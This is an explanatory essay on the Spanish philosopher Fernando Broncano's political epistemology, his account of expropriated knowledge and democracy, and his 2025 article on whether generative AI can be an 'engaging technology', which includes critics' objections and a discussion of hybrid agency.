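Broncano's books on knowledge start earlier, with *Saber en condiciones* (2003), whose subtitle describes it as an epistemology for sceptics and materialists. The title is a pun, since *en condiciones* can mean both "under conditions" and "properly". In *Racionalidad, acción y opacidad* (2017), he rejected defining rationality by ideal deliberation, without regard to who is deliberating or where, according to Corbí's *La epistemología como epistemología política* (2022). *Puntos ciegos* ("Blind Spots", 2019) is about public ignorance and private knowledge, and contains much of what he says about the state of present-day democracies. The fullest statement of his views on knowledge is *Conocimiento expropiado* ("Expropriated Knowledge", 2020).

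The 2020 book begins with Sosa's idea that knowledge is an achievement of the knower, which requires abilities that other people can damage. Because most of what anyone knows comes from other people, these include the abilities to ask, to tell and to be believed, all of which depend partly on social position. If a doctor dismisses a poor patient's account of her symptoms, for example, she is less likely to find out what is wrong with her. If she loses her job as a result, people may listen to her even less. Broncano thinks that social position and access to knowledge regularly affect each other in this way, and he makes their interaction the subject of political epistemology. He was still working out the definition in *¿Qué es lo político y lo epistémico de la epistemología política?* (2024), which describes the field as a family of topics in need of a common concept.

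The British philosopher Miranda Fricker named two forms of epistemic injustice in 2007. Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice makes a hearer give a speaker less credit than she deserves. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people lack the concepts to make sense of their own experience, as women did before the concept of sexual harassment existed. Broncano defines epistemic injustice more generally, as occurring whenever someone's social position interferes with their use of their abilities as a knower and lowers their authority. Medina (2022), in *Activismo epistémico y la epistemología del empoderamiento*, identifies three mechanisms in the book. Societies share distorted images of certain groups, obstruct the means by which those groups could interpret and express what happens to them, and design institutions that restrict them.

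In a journal symposium on the book, the philosopher Rosana Triviño raises a case of institutional design. Spanish law permits abortion but lets medical staff refuse on grounds of conscience, and Triviño argues that hospitals and staff misuse this right. In *Respuestas a los comentarios*, Broncano (2022) applies his distinction between authority and power to the case. A patient accepts a doctor's authority in medical matters, but when the doctor refuses solely out of moral conviction, that authority turns into power. What the woman knows of her own body and circumstances no longer counts, and in Broncano's terms the doctor has expropriated her knowledge.

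This seems too strong when applied to an individual doctor, who may believe everything the woman says and still refuse. It is more convincing when whole departments refuse, because then no one in the public system has to hear from the women who are sent away.

Broncano also uses "expropriation" in a more ordinary sense. Many people contribute to knowledge, and he argues that many current ways of managing it take over these common resources. A company that builds a product on public research and then restricts access to the results would be an example. For Broncano, this damages the network through which people share knowledge, which society needs in order to continue, and so does refusing to believe a woman. But using one word for both makes them look more alike than they are, because the company gains what others lose, while no one else acquires the knowledge of a woman whom nobody believes.

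### Knowledge and democracy

If knowledge is partly a common good, citizens may have a right to it. Moreno Pestaña considers this argument one of the book's important contributions. The American philosopher John Rawls based his theory of justice on the fair distribution of "primary goods", such as liberties and income, which people need whatever their plans. Broncano extends this approach to knowledge, but follows Michael Walzer in holding that societies decide what counts as a primary good through political struggles. On this view, citizens could have a right to see the passenger forecast for a tram line.

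He also rejects epistocracy, the proposal to give those who know more a greater say in political decisions. He argues that democracies use knowledge better because they draw on ordinary citizens as well as experts. His example is ancient Athens, which, in Zaragoza Bernal's (2021) summary, held off the Persian Empire because it could manage many kinds of knowledge.

Athens is a mixed example. Its assembly excluded women and slaves, and so made poor use of what most of the city's inhabitants knew. It also voted for a disastrous expedition to Sicily. Broncano acknowledges a tension between correct decisions and democratic ones, and uses the trial of Socrates to show that it has existed from the beginning.

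Zaragoza Bernal thinks the chapter on democracy is the best in the book, but he finds the whole unfocused, repetitive and poorly edited, with one quotation appearing on both page 240 and page 242. Medina's reservation is more philosophical. He thinks Broncano explains how people are harmed as knowers but not how they can repair that harm. He describes a jail in Durham, North Carolina, where staff ignored prisoners' individual complaints. The prisoners set up a committee to complain together, although the rules did not allow it. Broncano concedes the point. In later work he distinguishes fraternity, among people who share an experience of injustice, from solidarity, which people can offer without that experience.

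Corbí raises the harder problem of how people can judge between perspectives. Broncano calls knowledge an objective fact, but he also makes it depend on the knower's perspective and denies that anyone has a neutral one. Corbí finds that Broncano wants to combine objectivity with many points of view, but that the book lacks the concepts to do it. He suggests starting from the stories in which survivors of violence make sense of what happened to them, and treating scientific explanation as one kind of story.

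Broncano replies that any story leaves open whether it is true, a point he takes from the novelist J. M. Coetzee. He proposes that a common story is something people live through together as well as tell. He compares this to researchers who disagree about what they see in a Petri dish but have to arrive at a shared account. He worries that the example may be frivolous. A more serious difficulty is that the researchers already share methods and an interest in finding the answer, whereas a hospital department and the women it turns away may share neither.

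## What does he say about generative AI?

In *Las entrañas de la inteligencia artificial y lo entrañable de su uso*, an article in *Revista CTS*, Broncano (2025) asks whether general-purpose generative AI systems, which produce text, images or code on request, can be "engaging technologies". These are technologies that people can understand, control and make their own. His answer is ambivalent, because it depends on how the systems fit into users' lives. He also argues that the promised "singularity", when machines would surpass human intelligence, cannot come about. He concludes that people should think of these systems as tools within a framework of hybrid agency, in which people and artefacts act together.

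### Engaging technologies

The idea of engaging technologies (*tecnologías entrañables*) comes from Quintanilla, Broncano's doctoral supervisor. *Entrañable* describes something dear to a person, but Quintanilla uses it as the opposite of *extraño* (strange or alien). The English term is therefore "engaging" rather than "endearing", as Parselis (2025) explains in *Resonancias de las tecnologías entrañables*, the introduction to the issue's articles on the subject. Broncano's title adds a pun on *entrañas* (entrails).

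Quintanilla worried that as technologies became more useful, people understood and controlled them less. Marx had described workers as alienated from products that belong to someone else, and Quintanilla extended the idea to users. *El lugar de la estructura social capitalista* (Correa Lucero and González, 2014) discusses his explanation of why companies make opaque products. A company that wants to sell to everyone does best to "gild the pill", hiding the workings under a friendly surface so that customers have nothing to learn.

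Parselis dates Quintanilla's first outline of the idea to 2008, while Correa Lucero, in *Tecnologías entrañables e inteligencia artificial generativa*, reports a mention in 2002. Both can be right, since a mention is less than an outline. Quintanilla later drew up ten criteria, which Broncano takes from a chapter of 2015 and applies to AI one by one:

| Criterion | In favour of AI systems | Against |
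|---|---|---|
| Open: people can gain access to it and make it their own | Regulation could open up training and updating | The design of neural networks rules out openness |
| Versatile: it has alternative uses | General-purpose systems have many uses | The training data limit how different these can be |
| Docile: the user controls it | Answers depend on the user's prompt | The systems have a spontaneity of their own |
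| Limited: its consequences are foreseeable, or precaution applies | Single results may be predictable | The overall effect on society is hard to foresee |
| Reversible: people can go back | People could destroy the stored data and training facilities | Humanity will not unlearn how to build them |
| Recoverable: people maintain it and recover its waste | The products are partly immaterial | The infrastructure has enormous environmental costs |
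| Comprehensible: its design is transparent | The basic principles are only moderately difficult | Companies keep the details secret |
| Participatory: it helps people cooperate | The data come from human participation | Companies may have expropriated the data |
| Sustainable: it saves and recycles energy and resources | As for "recoverable" | As for "recoverable" |
| Socially responsible: it does not make the worst-off worse off | It could free people from the most stupid work | It could open new sides of human life to exploitation |

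Broncano calls this survey brief and not very careful, and some of the entries are doubtful. On openness, he seems to confuse a closed system with an opaque one. By 2023 companies such as Meta were releasing language models that anyone could download and retrain, even though nobody could fully explain how they worked internally. He is also too generous in calling the systems obviously participatory, since someone whose old blog posts end up in a training set has supplied material without cooperating with anyone.

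The criteria are not weighted, so they could hardly produce a single verdict. A hospital might care most about whether a system is comprehensible, and a poor school about whether it is open. Parselis therefore sees a need for more work on degrees of engagement and on the context in which people use each system.

### The case against the singularity

The American futurologist Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea of the singularity in 2005 and predicted that it would happen in 2045. Broncano distinguishes three limits that machines might exceed: the abilities of the most intelligent individuals, the collective intelligence of humanity, and the intelligence of people and machines working together. In the most extreme version, machines would redesign their own software and hardware, choose their own problems and pursue goals that might conflict with human interests. Such machines would not be docile,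 so the singularity would rule out AI as an engaging technology.

He starts from the premise that there will be no singularity until machines have a generality similar to that of the human species. He then sets out four grades of generality, each more demanding than the last.

At the lowest grade, a mind can recombine its concepts. The British philosopher Gareth Evans held that anyone who can think that John is happy must also be able to think that John is sad, or anything else she has a concept for. Chatbots appear to do this in conversation, but Broncano would also want to test them on recognizing images and dealing with real objects.

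The second grade connects concepts with skills, emotions and the body. When a detective says that only one explanation makes sense of the evidence, she relies on a background sense of what is plausible, which Broncano says involves hormones as well as neurons. He also says that GPT-4 has almost two billion parameters (the values that training adjusts) and the brain almost 800 billion. Both figures are far too low. His own estimate of 100 billion neurons with 7,000 synapses each comes to 700 trillion connections, and GPT-3, an older model, had 175 billion parameters. The mistake hardly affects his argument, because he says that the structure of the connections matters more than their number.

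The third grade requires a subject, with metacognition and an order of values. Metacognition means judging whether a task is too hard and, if so, giving it up before starting. An order of values determines what matters to someone and what she could not live with. Broncano thinks this separates an agent from a mere instrument. At the fourth grade, the subject also has lived experience. She connects what happens to her body and how she interprets other people's intentions into a story with a past, present and future.

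Broncano supposes for the sake of argument that a machine reaches the second grade, processes all human knowledge and solves problems that no human brain could. He says even this would not be the singularity, because the machine would still not be a subject.

This is the weakest step in the argument. As Broncano reports, Kurzweil defines the singularity as the point when machine intelligence surpasses humanity's collective intelligence. A machine might do that without experiencing anything, just as a chess program beats every grandmaster without caring about chess. Values are more relevant, since a machine with its own agenda needs some stable goals, but such goals do not obviously require a body or a life story. The higher grades show how different such a machine would be from a person, but not how much it could do.

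Broncano's remarks on metacognition are also in tension. He finds it more than doubtful that AI systems have any, yet he later praises recent training for making chatbots admit their limits more often. A chatbot that declines a task because it would probably fail is at least behaving as his definition of metacognition requires.

Broncano next uses the history of technology to return to his case against technological determinism. When Carl Benz patented his motor car in 1886, nothing in the patent meant that cities would fill with asphalt and millions of private cars. He argues that an invention's course depends on what people expect of it and how they use it, so no law of rapidly growing computing power has already determined the future of AI. This shows that an outcome is not inevitable, but not that it is impossible. Broncano is more cautious in the body of the article than in the abstract,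 saying in the body only that AI is unlikely to surpass human intelligence.

His last argument is that the novelty in what AI systems produce still comes largely from people. A language model learns statistical patterns from human writing, trainers correct it, and a user's prompt triggers its output. A human brain also generates its own questions, dreams and projects. Broncano gives the example of Claude Monet, who may only have recombined what was already around him but judged which combinations mattered for his own world of colour.

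This seems to contradict the table, where he treats spontaneity as making the systems less docile. He probably means two different things. A chatbot's answers can surprise the user, which makes it less docile, but it does not set itself problems, so he can still call it a tool.

### A writer and a chatbot

Broncano calls generative AI tools intelligent, relatively autonomous, creative in a certain sense, and able to find patterns that people would miss or take far too long to find. He does not settle whether they understand anything. Even if human understanding rested on statistical associations, he says, the brain would still differ from a language model in its spontaneity. But he denies that these tools have projects and values of their own, and so that they have any intention or agency apart from people.

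Broncano thinks human intelligence is not purely individual, and that without networks of other minds, artefacts and shared memories, a single person would be little cleverer than a member of a closely related species. Someone who works with an AI system is therefore relying on things outside their own mind, as Broncano's cyborgs have always done. Parselis concludes from this that one should evaluate the tool in relation to people, not on its own.

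Suppose a retired teacher is writing a history of her village with a chatbot (the example is not Broncano's). The chatbot suggests telling the story by date. Seeing that dull plan gives her the idea of organizing the book around the old mill instead. The chatbot then drafts a vivid paragraph about a flood in 1911, but she finds no flood in the parish records and deletes the paragraph. The book is a product of hybrid agency, because neither she nor the chatbot would have written it alone, and it draws on the many people whose writing trained the model. But she chose the subject, knew which sources to trust and decided what mattered.

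Now suppose a website pays her to publish thirty such histories a week. She uses the same chatbot, but she has no time to check for floods and soon stops asking what matters about each village. The chatbot used to extend her abilities, but now it replaces her judgement. In this sense, Broncano's first answer depends on how AI enters people's lives. He blames bad combinations of people and AI partly on evaluating the technology separately from its users, and partly on companies that compete for a monopoly instead of developing modest systems for particular problems.

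Broncano wrote part of his article at the end of 2023, when most people knew generative AI as a chatbot. He submitted it to the journal in June 2024, and the final version dates from January 2025. By late 2026, AI agents carry out long tasks alone or in large teams. The teacher in the earlier example could ask such a system for the whole book, and it could search digitized archives, choose a theme, write the chapters and check them before she read any of it. "Tool" fits this much less well, because the system has made most of the choices that were hers before. Someone defending hybrid agency could reply, though Broncano does not, that she still gave it the task, that other people wrote the records, and that she decides whether to publish. An editor who commissions a book also leaves most of the choices to someone else. This reply supports calling the arrangement "hybrid" but not calling the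 system a "tool", since nobody calls an author an editor's tool. It also makes the teacher's part depend on whether she can still check the result and reject it. Broncano left some room for more capable AI. He wrote that it would be truly astonishing if AI came to move through open physical and social environments and solve entirely new problems, and that such abilities would bring it closer to animals, including humans.

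### Who controls the tool?

Correa Lucero objects to the word "tool" for a different reason. The teacher can rewrite her prompt, but she has no say over the training data, the servers, the price or the next version of the model. He calls this "infrastructural alienation", meaning that a technology feels close and easy to control while other people control the conditions that make it work. A friendlier chatbot makes those conditions harder to notice. He does not reject hybrid agency, but he argues that it depends on who owns and runs this infrastructure. If the company withdraws the model, the teacher immediately loses what it contributed to her work.

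Broncano had seen much of this. He writes of the expropriation of data, a term from his 2020 book, and of corporate secrecy and the race for monopoly. He and Correa Lucero disagree more about how far people can still change course. Both use the example of the car, which for Broncano shows that an invention's future is not fixed. Correa Lucero agrees, but points out that once people have built a city around the car, their children and grandchildren have to live with the result. He thinks writers on engaging technologies often move too quickly from the fact that technology could be different to the hope that better values and more discussion will change it.

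This is a fair criticism, and Broncano's own idea of pragmatic possibility supports it. A village library that wants a chatbot under its own control needs a model it is allowed to use, a computer to run it and someone to maintain it. Freely downloadable models help with the first need, though a large company still has to train most of them.

Broncano looks to international legal institutions to regulate AI, and mentions the European Union's work on rules for it. He accepts that companies will probably keep their designs confidential and that the inner connections of neural networks will remain opaque. But he wants laws as soon as possible that require transparency about how companies train their systems, how they take data and content, and which uses make people less capable. He also calls for democratic control of cyberspace by the people who produce and maintain it, and compares this project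 to decolonization.

He writes that people should fear AI itself less than the "dark powers" of other humans, which are far more dangerous, irrational and cruel. He also fears that wars may become the laboratories where AI acquires the abilities it still lacks. These dangers are serious, but an AI agent can also cause harm by pursuing a badly chosen goal for a careless owner who wishes nobody ill. Transparency about training data would not stop the agent, and democratic control would help only if someone could notice the harm and interrupt the agent in time.
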